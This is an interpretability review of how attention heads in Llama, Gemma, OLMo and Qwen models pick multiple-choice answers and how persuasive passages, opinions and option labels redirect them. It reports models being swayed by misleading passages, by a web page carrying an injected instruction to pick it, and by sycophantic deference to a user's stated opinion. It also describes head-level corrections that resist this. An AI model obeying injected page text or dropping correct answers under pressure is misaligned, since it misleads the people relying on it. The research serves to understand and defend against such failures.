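Misleading text changes a model's answer mainly by changing where a few attention heads in its middle layers attend. Sun and colleagues call them decision heads and found them by patching: copying such a head's output from the clean run into the persuasive run strongly restores the original answer. Each of the four models in the study (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B) has one or two of these heads, such as L17H24 in Llama. These heads attend mostly to the line break at the end of an option and copy that option's identity to the final token. Misleading text can redirect them only by changing the vectors that their QK circuits compare.

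The team used two tasks, factual questions and a choice among web pages. In the factual questions, the passage that argues for a wrong option comes before the list of options, so the vectors at the options can contain information from the passage. In the web task, the model picks the best of four pages for a search query, and one page may contain an injected instruction to choose that page.

### One number for each option

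The score that a decision head gives to position $j$ depends on the final token's vector, the vector at $j$ and a fixed matrix:

$$s_j = r_T^\top M\, r_j, \qquad M = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The matrix can compare the two vectors along many directions at once. Sun and colleagues tested whether one direction on each side is enough. They looked for unit vectors $u_q$ and $u_k$ for which the rank-one matrix $u_q u_q^\top M u_k u_k^\top$ gives nearly the same scores as $M$. Putting this matrix into the formula splits the score into three numbers:

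$$s_j \approx \underbrace{(u_q^\top r_T)}_{a}\;\underbrace{(u_q^\top M u_k)}_{\gamma}\;\underbrace{(u_k^\top r_j)}_{b_j}$$

The query term $a$ comes from the final token, and $\gamma$ comes from the model's weights. Both are the same for every option, so only the key-side value $b_j$ can favour one option over another. The ratio of the attention weights on C and B is

$$\frac{\alpha_C}{\alpha_B} = e^{a\gamma\,(b_C - b_B)}$$

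If $a\gamma$ is positive, the option with the largest $b$ gets the most attention. A larger $a$ makes the head's attention sharper but can't change which option gets the most. If $a\gamma$ were negative, the option with the smallest $b$ would get the most attention instead.

For example, suppose that $a\gamma = 2$, that C is correct, and that a passage in favour of B raises B's value from 0.2 to 2.0:

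| Option | $b$ without the passage | Attention | $b$ with the passage | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The value at C hasn't changed, but C loses most of its attention because B now has a higher value. Halving $a\gamma$ would narrow the gap, but B would still lead by 0.50 to 0.30.

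Sun and colleagues call $u_k$ the option-routing feature. Their fitting procedure forced the query term to be positive on the training prompts. The query term was also positive on every test prompt, for all five heads and both tasks, which the procedure did not guarantee.

They measured the fit on unseen prompts in three ways. Top-three overlap is the share of the head's three most attended tokens that the approximation also puts in its top three. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the two attention patterns differ, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. Regret is the attention lost by picking the approximation's top token instead of the head's own. On the factual questions, the results were:

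| Head | Top-three overlap | Divergence | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L17H24 | 75% | 0.052 | 0.006 |
| Gemma L29H11 | 75% | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| OLMo L18H19 | 80% | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Qwen L24H29 | 77% | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| Qwen L24H31 | 75% | 0.037 | 0.004 |

This is a good fit for a single direction, though the fit was weaker for Qwen on the web task, where the overlap for L24H29 fell to 64 per cent. All three measures cover every token in the prompt, so a high score may partly reflect that $u_k$ separates the ends of options from ordinary text, which is easier than ranking the four options.

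The formula also leaves out rotary position encoding, which makes $\gamma$ depend on the distance between tokens. The omission seems harmless here, because when the team removed the rotation from the heads' full calculation, the same option still received the most attention in 94 to 100 per cent of prompts.

If the approximation is right, the query at the final token contains almost no information about which option to pick. In Chinchilla's correct letter heads, by contrast, only the part of the query that varied with the answer identified the correct label. The decision heads are more like those Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a constant part of the query matched a "correct answer" feature at the option.

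### Steering the choice

To test whether the feature controls the answer, Sun and colleagues edited the decision heads' keys. They removed the component along $W_K u_k$ from every token's key, then added a chosen amount of it to the key at the end of one option, measured in standard deviations of the feature's usual values across option endings. They targeted A, B, C and D in turn on each prompt, so if the edit had no effect, the model would pick the target exactly 25 per cent of the time.

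At +8 standard deviations, the models picked the target this often:

| Model | Factual questions | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 61% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 88% | 69% |
| Qwen3 4B (both heads) | 90% | 72% |

Two controls stayed between 24.5 and 25.1 per cent. One made the same kind of edit along random directions perpendicular to the fitted feature. The other steered the value vector at the target and kept the attention weights fixed.

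One of the four targets is always the option the model would have picked anyway, so these figures overstate how often the edit changed an answer. On factual questions where the original answer differed from the target, Llama switched to the target 41 per cent of the time and Qwen 86 per cent.

Eight standard deviations is a very large push. A big enough addition along a direction that matches the query will attract a head's attention, so the informative result is that the model's answer often changes too. The test confirms that the heads' attention strongly controls the answer, but it doesn't show that persuasive text normally moves the feature that far. In Llama, even this push on L17H24 left more than half of the other answers unchanged, so other components must also influence the choice.

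### Earlier heads that read the passage

The decision heads read the option-routing feature from the options, so earlier layers must have written it there. To trace it, Sun and colleagues needed a prompt that kept most of the passage but no longer persuaded the model, so they replaced the name of the promoted answer with a generic phrase. In a passage in favour of Christopher Columbus, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". Columbus remained among the options. They kept a replacement only if the model then answered correctly.

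Next, they patched the attention output of one earlier layer at a time, at the tokens of the option list. They copied it from the persuasive run into the anonymised run to test whether it is enough to bring persuasion back, and in the other direction to test whether persuasion depends on it. They call the first test recovery and the second corruption, which can be confusing because "recovery" brings back the wrong answer.

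Such a patch might affect the answer without involving the decision heads. To check, the team repeated each patch while holding the decision heads' attention at its values from before the patch. They also inserted the attention weights that the patch had produced into an unpatched run. If the patch works by redirecting these heads, the first test should remove its effect and the second should reproduce it. Both tests indicated that the decision heads' attention carries a substantial part of the effect. Including a few neighbouring heads generally accounted for more of it.

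To identify individual heads, they then tested every head before the decision layer. A head qualified if the options sent at least 10 per cent of their attention to the passage through it, and if patching it alone moved the correct answer's probability by at least one point in the expected direction. From each model they selected eight heads and patched all eight together. The table gives the share of the probability gap between the two runs that this closed:

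| Model | Persuasive outputs into the anonymised run | Anonymised outputs into the persuasive run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% |

In Gemma, most of the persuasive effect depends on these eight heads, but they are far from enough to produce it by themselves. The figures for Qwen are low partly because they are measured in probabilities. Inserting the persuasive outputs cut the correct answer's lead over the promoted one by almost 16 logits, which would reverse the choice if the two answers were close, but in Qwen they are usually far apart.

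These heads attend disproportionately to keywords such as names, but most of their attention to the passage goes to other text. From the text of the promoted option, they send about 40 per cent of their attention to the passage. Pieces of names and other entities receive 29 per cent of that share, although they make up only 5.5 per cent of the passage. Other words receive 53 per cent, and punctuation receives most of the rest. From the line break at the end of an option, where the decision heads read, entities receive only 11 per cent of the attention to the passage. The information may therefore reach the line break in several steps.

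Sun and colleagues also checked whether earlier heads write in the direction that the decision heads read. Let $B$ be an earlier head's OV circuit, followed by an estimate of how the layers in between transform its output. The composition score is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert u_k^\top B \rVert}{\lVert B \rVert}$$

The square of a head's score is the share of its possible output, measured by squared size, that lies along $u_k$. The scores were generally highest several layers before the decision heads, in broadly the same regions where patching had the largest effects. The first version of the study found the strongest effect in layers 8 to 12 of Llama. The alignment is consistent with the causal results but is not itself a causal test.

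### Persuasion without the name

These results might mean that the options simply match a name in the passage. The anonymised passages can't show whether persuasion needs the name, because the team kept only those that failed to persuade. So they ran a separate test in which they replaced each name with a description that still identified the answer, such as "the Father of History" for "Herodotus".

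They took the questions that each model answered correctly without a passage and counted how often it gave a wrong answer with one:

| Model | Passage with the name | Passage with a description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63% | 39% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 27% |

The name makes a passage more persuasive, but a passage can persuade without it. When the team repeated the search for important heads on the successful descriptions, the same decision heads ranked highest in all four models. Restoring the output of Llama's L17H24 closed 67 per cent of the gap in the correct answer's probability. Restoring only how the head divided its attention among the four options closed 62 per cent.

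A head that only matches repeated words could not connect "the Father of History" with the option "Herodotus", so some component before the decision heads must use knowledge of who the phrase refers to. That component may not be one of the eight heads from each model, since the search for them used passages that contained the name.

### A small correction to the keys

If persuasion works by changing the keys that a decision head compares, a small change to how the head computes its keys should make the model more resistant. Sun and colleagues trained a rank-2 correction, which can read only two directions of the vector at each token:

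$$k_j = \left(W_K + B A^\top\right) r_j$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are new matrices with two columns each. The correction applies only to the decision heads' attention from the final token, and every original weight stays fixed. Training rewarded correct answers under persuasion and higher attention scores for the correct option than for the promoted one. It also penalised changes to the model's answers on clean prompts.

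On factual questions kept out of training, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy under persuasion | With the correction | Clean decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 75% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68% | 80% | 96% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 49% | 90% | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 75% | 95% |

The gains range from 12 to 41 points. Training randomly chosen heads in the same way gained less than one point, as did untrained corrections of similar size. Reversing the sign of the learned correction made the models much easier to persuade, and Llama's accuracy fell to 22 per cent. The estimates are imprecise because the test sets are small. The 95 per cent interval for Llama's corrected accuracy runs from 65 to 85 per cent.

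The correction also worked on types of argument that were left out of its training. When the team trained it on two of the three types (logic, credibility and emotion), accuracy on the third rose by 9 to 45 points, depending on the model and the type. The correction evidently doesn't depend only on the wording of one kind of appeal.

On the web task, a correction trained to suppress the injected page cut Llama's rate of choosing that page from 84 to 37 per cent, and OLMo's from 47 to 2 per cent. But when no page contained an injection, the corrected models kept only 68 to 82 per cent of their original choices. This is partly because the team required corrections to preserve only 75 per cent of decisions on validation data, whereas on the factual questions it required 90 per cent accuracy on clean prompts. Some of the changes may do no harm, since the original choice of page isn't necessarily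 the best one. Still, a defence that changes up to a third of a search tool's choices on untampered pages would be hard to justify.

### Transmitting an earlier judgement

The correction works on unseen questions, which shows that the vectors of the correct and promoted options already differ in a consistent way before a decision head reads them. The correction applies the same two-direction rule to every token on every prompt and uses no separate information about the facts, so without that difference it could not raise the correct option above the promoted one. Results from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction of a vector, support this. On persuaded prompts from unseen questions, the probe distinguished the correct option's tokens from the promoted option's with 81 to 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

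If the options already carry such a mark, a decision head passes on a choice computed in earlier layers by attending to the option with the highest value and copying that option's identity. Persuasion can make the head select the wrong option without damaging it, because the head has no independent way to distinguish a high value that came from a fact from one that came from a passage. Consistent with this, L17H24 was also the most important head when Sun and colleagues gave Llama genuine new evidence that justified a different answer.

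Because of the causal mask, A's value can't encode whether A is better than the options after it. The model has to compare the four values at or after the last option. The softmax inside a decision head can do this, so the head may select the answer rather than only transmit it, even though earlier layers evaluated the options.

Language models also seem able to store judgements at list items in other tasks. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found two strategies for picking items that meet a condition. In the more general one, a few heads encode the condition in their queries and apply it as they read the items. In the other, the model tests each item early and stores the result as a flag in the item's representation. The option-routing feature resembles this flag.

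Persuasive text can also act without going through the options. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a user's opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", led a model to abandon a correct answer. They patched in the final token's residual stream from a run without the opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, this began to restore the original answer at about layer 12. When they instead swapped the labels of two options and stated no opinion, the patch had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The opinion had therefore reached the final token several layers before the answer did.

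Chen and colleagues traced this signal to early "opinion heads". Disabling a few of them in Llama removed most of the sycophantic answers with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The signal was spread across more heads in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same when the opinion described an answer without sharing any words with it, but only four did when the user just asked "Are you sure?" In that case, several other heads encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

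The order of the text may explain part of the difference. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, the opinion came after the options, so the options' vectors could not contain it and the model had to use another route. That route would put information about the preferred option into the query, which is only a scale in the rank-one account.

### How facts set the mark

On a clean prompt, the correct option attracts most of a decision head's attention, and nobody has traced how it gets its high value. The experiments on earlier heads could not reveal this because they compared persuasive and anonymised prompts, which contain the same question and options and so require the same facts.

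MLPs might retrieve facts about each option at its own tokens, attention heads might match the option with the question, or both might contribute. To find out, researchers could write pairs of questions with the same four options but different correct answers, then patch earlier components at the option tokens.

Whatever marks an option as the answer may be partly separate from what makes a model defer to a user. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering a small set of middle-layer heads reduced sycophancy most effectively. These heads attend unusually strongly to the user's expressions of doubt. The steering direction overlapped little with directions that earlier research had linked to truthfulness.

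## Whether the option is chosen before its label is found

A model that answers "C" may first select the option "yellow" and then find its letter, or it may select the letter directly. Wong and colleagues argue that the model selects the option first and then binds it to its letter. They looked for each step at several positions in the prompt, not only at the final token, in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

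They used two sets of questions. One was a version of the colour questions that doesn't name the object ("This object is white. What color is this object?"), so the model can't answer from what it knows about the object. The other was a set of 2,365 four-option school science questions from ARC-Easy, which are harder to answer by matching a word in the question.

### A winner at the end of the list

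Wong and colleagues trained a linear probe on ARC-Easy to detect, from the line break after each option, whether that option was correct. The probe improved with depth and stayed accurate in the late layers. It also picked the right colour every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen, without any training on colours. The options therefore seem to carry a general mark of correctness, at the same kind of token that the decision heads read. The paper describes the probe's target both as the correct option and as the option the model selects, so it is unclear which option is marked when the model is wrong.

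A second probe predicted the winning option from a single token after the list. At the line break that ends the list, where the model has just processed all four options, the probe could identify the winning option from the intermediate layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy was low until the later layers, where it rose sharply.

To find out whether this probe was reading a place in the list or a letter, the team shuffled the letters, left the contents in place, and scored the same probe against both targets:

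| Where the probe reads | Scored by the winner's place | Scored by the winner's new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | High in middle layers | Fails in every layer |
| Tokens just before the answer | Fails | Rises late, to nearly perfect |

If "yellow" is third and its label is now A, the probe detects "third" at the end of the list and A just before the answer. Wong and colleagues call the early signal a choice in "content space", but it encodes the option's position in the list rather than the word "yellow". The late switch from usual to unfamiliar labels in Olmo and Qwen fits the same order.

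An option's position in the list is more separate from its letter in Llama than in Qwen. When the team shuffled the letters, the arrangement of the label vectors still mostly followed the order of the list in Llama but changed substantially in Qwen.

### Which signals control the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Wong and colleagues patched only the part of a vector that their probe reads. For a probe direction $w$ of length 1, the patch is

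$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{altered}} + \big(w^\top r_{\text{clean}} - w^\top r_{\text{altered}}\big)\,w$$

They measured the share of the gap in the clean answer's logit that the patch closed.

Patching the winner at the line break after the list or at "Answer" had almost no effect on the letter. The effect rose sharply only at the final token, the opening bracket. This weakens the two-stage account, because the choice can be read early but changing it there barely affects the letter. The model might keep other copies of the choice, or it might compute a winner at the line break and then answer by some other route.

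Patching the mark on individual options did change the answer, depending on how the team matched the options of the two prompts. Suppose that "yellow" is option A in the clean prompt and that the altered prompt swaps it with "grey", option B. Matching by content copies the mark from "yellow" to "yellow". Matching by label copies it from "yellow" to "grey", which is now option A, and copies the mark of "grey" to "yellow". In other pairs the team swapped the labels instead of the contents. The table gives the share of the gap closed:

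| Patch at the options' line breaks | Llama, labels swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, labels swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only, matched by content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mark only, matched by label | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole vector, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole vector, matched by label | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

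Wong and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the mark is coupled to the label. A simpler explanation is that the model prints the label of whichever option has the mark, as we would expect from the option-routing feature. "Yellow" is correct in both prompts, so copying its mark onto itself should do almost nothing, while copying it onto "grey" marks option A as correct. This explanation doesn't account for one of Llama's scores being as low as −0.28.

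The third row suggests that some of the binding happens early. Copying the whole vector from "yellow" to "yellow" barely changes the mark but moves both models most of the way to the clean prompt's letter. The vector at the line break must therefore also carry the option's place or label. A head that attends there could copy the letter directly, without a separate step to find the label after the choice.

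These experiments locate the two stages by position and layer. Wong and colleagues leave finding the attention heads involved for future work. They also caution that they tested two fairly small models with one prompt template. The sizes of the two patching effects aren't directly comparable, because the patch on an option changes a single direction and the patch on the winner changes several.

### Putting the options before the question

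In all these prompts, the question comes before the options. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a LessWrong post, examines what happens when the options come first. It argues against the idea that models choose mainly by reading a mark of correctness at the end of each option. For example, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe answer selection heads as keyed by "correct answer" features on ordinary questions.

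Because of the causal mask, if the answer options come before the question, the model computes the vectors at "yellow" before it processes anything about corn. Those vectors are the same whether the question is about corn or the sky, so they can't encode that "yellow" is correct. If the model still answers well, it must be choosing in another way.

Even when the question comes first, a model may also be unable to mark an option as correct while reading it. For example, if the question asks which of two rock-paper-scissors moves wins, the model can't tell whether the first option is correct until it has read the second.

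The author tested Llama 3 models on ARC-Easy, simple addition, vocabulary definitions and a word-matching task that asks which option is a given word. Some models did well whether the question or the options came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 98.6 per cent on ARC-Easy with the question first and 91.8 per cent with the options first. Llama 3.2 3B got every word-matching question right in both orders.

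The usual loss of accuracy was fairly small, according to the post, but some losses were large. On another of the four tasks, the same 70B model fell from 80.8 to 44.4 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved on one task, from 41.8 to 74.8 per cent. The author looked for heads only where a model scored at least 90 per cent in both orders. This ensures there is a working mechanism to study, but it leaves out the cases where losing the marks might have done the most harm.

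Options can contain hints about the answer even without a question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed models only the options. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat a baseline of always giving the most common answer. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) also studies how much the options influence a model's choice regardless of the question. When the options come first, an option's vectors could therefore hold a guess about which answer is likely, but that guess can't depend on the question. Such a guess can't explain perfect scores on word matching, where any of the listed words could be the one requested.

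*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compares prompts that put a reading passage before the question and options with prompts that put it after them. Decoder models are less accurate when the passage comes last, because the causal mask then stops the options' vectors from reflecting it. Models whose encoders have no such mask show only a minimal gap between the two orders. Those models differ in other ways too, but the result fits the view that decoder models normally evaluate each option as they process it.

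### The same heads in both orders

To compare the mechanisms, the LessWrong author followed the first part of the Chinchilla study. For each of three combinations of model and task, the author listed the heads that together supply 80 per cent of the direct effect on the answer, once for each order. The lists were nearly identical, with the same heads at the top in the same sequence. The author also sorted the heads into five types by their average attention on correctly answered questions. Four types resemble Chinchilla's correct letter, single-letter, uniform and amplification heads. The fifth, correct-newline heads, attends to the line break after the correct option.

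The correct-newline heads are the most relevant to the dispute. When the options come before the question, the line break after "yellow" can't encode whether yellow is correct, so a head that attends to it must select it based on something specific to the question.

However, the author measured only direct effects and attention, and changed nothing inside the models. Both orders require the model to print a letter, so the same heads would probably raise the letter's logit even if the choice happened differently. The author acknowledges that a circuit using correctness marks could work through indirect effects, which neither list would show, or through the same heads.

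The same head could select an option whether the question comes before or after the options. If the question comes first, a nearly constant query could pick out the option whose key carries the mark. If the options come first, their keys can't depend on the question, but the query can encode what the question asks for. The head's OV circuit could copy the selected option in both cases.

The rank-one account from Sun and colleagues can't explain the second case. When the options come first, their key-side values (0.5, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.3 in the earlier example) are the same for every question. A positive query term selects C and a negative one selects B, so A and D can never be selected. The query and keys need at least two directions for every option to be selectable. For instance, if the four keys sit at the corners of a square, a query that points toward a corner selects the option there.

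The LessWrong argument therefore shows that marks on the options can't be the only way models choose, and that the rank-one account can't be right for prompts with the options first. Models may still use the marks when the question comes first, and Sharma and colleagues found that they do in a similar task. Their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, had to pick the list item that met a condition, such as being a fruit. It scored 99.3 per cent whether the question came before or after the list.

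The model used different mechanisms for the two prompt orders, despite the equal scores. Sharma and colleagues replaced the vectors at each item with vectors for the same item from a text without the question, which removes any flag marking the item as meeting the condition. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent when the question came first but stayed at 96 per cent when it came last. They also planted the flag on a wrong item and inserted a different condition at the last two tokens. When they inserted the condition in an early or middle layer of a question-first prompt, the model chose the flagged item regardless of the original and inserted conditions.

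Queries mattered more when the list came first. The team copied the queries of the selecting heads, which it calls filter heads, from one list-first prompt to another. In 86 per cent of cases, the model then applied the first prompt's condition to the second prompt's list. The same transfer almost never worked between question-first prompts, but queries copied from question-first prompts into list-first prompts worked in 40 per cent of cases. The heads' queries therefore carried part of the condition even when the model relied mostly on flags.

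On lettered questions with the options first, disabling 45 filter heads reduced accuracy from 100 to 0.4 per cent, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. Heads of this kind are therefore needed for lettered answers. However, the comparison of the two orders used lists without letters, so it does not show whether the heads that select lettered options switch between marks and queries in the same way.

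### Patching the same heads under both orders

An experiment could settle this by keeping the four options fixed and changing only the question. The wording from Wong and colleagues makes this easy because changing one word changes the correct option. In the corn list, "This object is yellow" makes C correct, and "This object is blue" makes D correct. A researcher would run both questions in both orders, find the heads that select the option, and copy either their keys at the options or their queries at the final token from the "blue" run into the "yellow" run.

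| Copied from the "blue" run | Question first, if marks decide | Question first, if queries decide | Options first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys at the options | Answer moves to D | Answer stays C | No change possible |
| Queries at the final token | Answer stays C | Answer moves to D | Answer should move to D |

When the options come first, the keys are identical in both runs, so copying them can't change the answer, and this condition also checks that the experiment works. If copying the queries changed the answer in both orders and copying the keys did nothing, the key-side account would be wrong even for ordinary prompts. If the keys controlled the answer when the question came first and the queries controlled it when the options came first, the same heads would be using two methods. A mixture is quite likely, given the partial transfer of queries that Sharma and colleagues found.

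The test would have to patch the heads together as well as singly, since Sharma and colleagues found that other heads often counteract a change to one. The earliest selecting heads would be the most informative. An early head might choose by reading a mark on the option and pass the result into a later head's query, as Chinchilla's content gatherers do for its correct letter heads. Patching only the later head would then make the choice look query-driven, even though it began with the mark. The colour wording also lets a head match repeated words, so the test would need a second set of questions whose answers require knowledge.

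## Heads that favour particular labels

Reordering or relabelling the options of a question can change a model's answer, even though neither changes which content is correct. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system answered 50 questions about research papers and chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, though the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. The system may have preferred the letter D or the last place in the list, but the two can't be separated from these counts because D always came last.

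### A preference for a letter or for a place

Suppose that two models have no idea what colour corn is. One always prints A, and the other always prints the label of whichever option comes first:

| Change to the prompt | Options as printed | Model that prefers A | Model that prefers first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A grey, B pink, C yellow, D blue | A (grey) | A (grey) |
| Contents moved, labels in order | A blue, B grey, C pink, D yellow | A (blue) | A (blue) |
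| Labels moved, contents in place | C grey, A pink, D yellow, B blue | A (pink) | C (grey) |
| Whole lines moved | D blue, A grey, B pink, C yellow | A (grey) | D (blue) |

Moving only the contents of the options reveals a bias, but because A stays in first place, it can't distinguish a model that favours the label A from one that favours the first position. Moving only the labels, or moving each label together with its content, can distinguish them.

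Whether a model is biased more by an option's label or by its position seems to depend on the task. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), the paper that introduced PriDe, measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. Shuffling the letters hardly changed this variation, while removing them and asking for the answer's content usually reduced it, so the paper attributes the variation mainly to the letters. But for Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the variation on two of three question sets. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models given long lists of candidates favour early positions even when the numbering runs backwards.

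In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested label changes and order changes separately on a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had already trained to resist bias. (This is not the team behind PriDe.) On JudgeBench, where the model picks the better of two responses, it made the same choice 79 per cent of the time when only the labels changed, but 46 per cent when only the order changed. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the figures were 96 and 92 per cent.

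### How often answers change, and where they land

A model that often prints A may have a weak preference that affects many questions or a strong one that affects a few. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate these cases by asking each question once per rotation of its contents, so that every content appears once beside every letter. If the model sticks to one content, its answers fall once on each letter. Only questions on which it changes its mind can make the totals uneven, which gives an exact identity:

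$$\text{SD of the letters' shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes. The skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares on those questions only. For example, two models might both print A 32.5 per cent of the time overall. One changes its answer on 10 per cent of questions and always prints A on them. The other changes its answer on 40 per cent and prints A on about 44 per cent of those, with the rest spread evenly among the other letters.

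Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell almost consistently as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Answers changed mostly on questions where the model's top two options were close in probability, while the skew followed the model's general preference for certain letters. PriDe reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining each order of the options with its reverse reduced the flip rate much more, partly because the model gave the same wrong answer every time on more questions. The share of such questions rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

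Stronger models still have some bias. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about videos. On one set of questions, the small Phi-3.5 chose the last option 7.5 percentage points less often than that option was correct. For the two frontier models in the comparison, the shortfalls were 1.6 and 0.6 points.

### Heads that respond to the choice of symbols

In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) looked for the attention heads behind a related problem they call option symbol bias. They kept the option contents in place and replaced the labels A–D with i–iv, 1–4 or x1–x4. They tested Llama 2 at three sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on MMLU and on RACE, a set of middle-school and high-school reading-comprehension questions.

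Accuracy differed by about 10 points on average between the best and worst sets of symbols. The largest gap was almost 26 points, for Mistral on the middle-school questions. Most of the average gap comes from Roman numerals, which were the worst set in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Without them, the average gap would be under 4 points. This bias differs from a preference for A over B, because a model can do badly with Roman numerals without favouring any one of them.

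To find the heads responsible, Yang and colleagues used path patching between prompts that differed only in their symbols, and measured each head's direct effect on the correct answer's logit:

$$e = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{reference}} - \text{logit}_{\text{changed}}}$$

If the correct answer's logit is 10 with the reference symbols, 6 with the changed symbols and 9.6 after the patch, the head's effect is −0.10. The team counted a head as important if its effect was more negative than −0.04.

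Only a small fraction of the heads in Llama 2 7B passed, almost all of them in layers 15 to 25 of 32 (a relative depth of 0.47 to 0.78). The two strongest, L18H31 and L24H29, attend mainly to the option labels, and L18H31 attends most to the label that the model then outputs. Llama 2 13B and Mistral also had few important heads, which were in the middle and later layers.

This measure would probably find heads like these even in a model with no bias. Suppose the third option is correct and is labelled C in one prompt and iii in the other. A head that copies the correct label writes C in the first prompt and iii in the second. Replacing its first output with its second therefore lowers the logit of C, even though the head copies the correct label in both prompts. The measure also misses heads that act by changing where later heads attend.

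### Amplifying the answer in 32 heads

The team then edited the 32 heads of Llama 2 7B with the strongest effects, about 3 per cent of the total. They reasoned that a head's output $v$ combines a bias and an answer, and that the answers cancel out in its average output $\bar v$ over many questions and symbols. Their edit moves the output away from this average:

$$v_{\text{edited}} = v + \alpha w\,(v - \bar v) = \bar v + (1 + \alpha w)(v - \bar v)$$

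Heads with stronger effects get a larger weight $w$, and the team set $\alpha$ to 20. For comparison, they also set the outputs of the same heads to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Symbols | MMLU, original | MMLU, zeroed | MMLU, edited | RACE-Middle, original | RACE-Middle, zeroed | RACE-Middle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 36.5 | 34.5 | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
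| i–iv | 25.5 | 32.5 | 35.9 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 39.3 |
| 1–4 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 39.1 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| x1–x4 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 49.8 |

The edit reduced the gap between the best and worst symbols from 13.6 to 3.7 points on MMLU and from 23.5 to 11.9 on RACE-Middle, but only from 14.0 to 10.2 on the high-school questions. Most of the improvement came from Roman numerals, where the original model was close to guessing.

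The second form of the equation shows that the edit amplifies the question-specific part of a head's output and leaves the average output $\bar v$, which is supposed to contain the bias, unchanged. The weights average 1 across the 32 heads, so with $\alpha = 20$ the question-specific part of a typical head's output becomes about 21 times as large. The gains may therefore come from a stronger answer signal that outweighs the bias.

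The evidence that these particular heads cause the bias is fairly weak. Yang and colleagues don't report testing the same edit on randomly chosen heads. They took the averages from the same benchmarks and symbol sets that they used for testing. They edited only this one model, and at $\alpha = 100$ the model began to produce noise instead of valid labels. They didn't measure how the edit affects tasks other than multiple choice.

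### GPT-2's preference for A

An earlier study, *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024), found a preference for one letter mainly in MLPs. It examined four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which often print A regardless of the question. On test questions where A was never correct, the 774-million-parameter model printed it at least 97 per cent of the time.

An MLP's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which are learned in training and then stay fixed. The prompt determines their weights. The team projected the value vectors onto the vocabulary and found a few in late layers that strongly favour A. In the 774-million-parameter model, the main one is in layer 34 of 36, and the tokens it raises most include "A", "An" and "Aires". If the prompt gives such a vector a large weight, the logit of A rises whichever option is correct.

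Li and Gao edited these vectors by subtracting the output direction of A and adding eight times the direction of the correct letter. Accuracy reached 100 per cent in many tests, but the edit, as described, gives the model the correct answer. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 is very unlikely to have scored 100 per cent on five-option commonsense questions without that help. The experiment shows that these vectors can control which letter a model prints, but it does not show that the models can answer the questions once the bias is removed.

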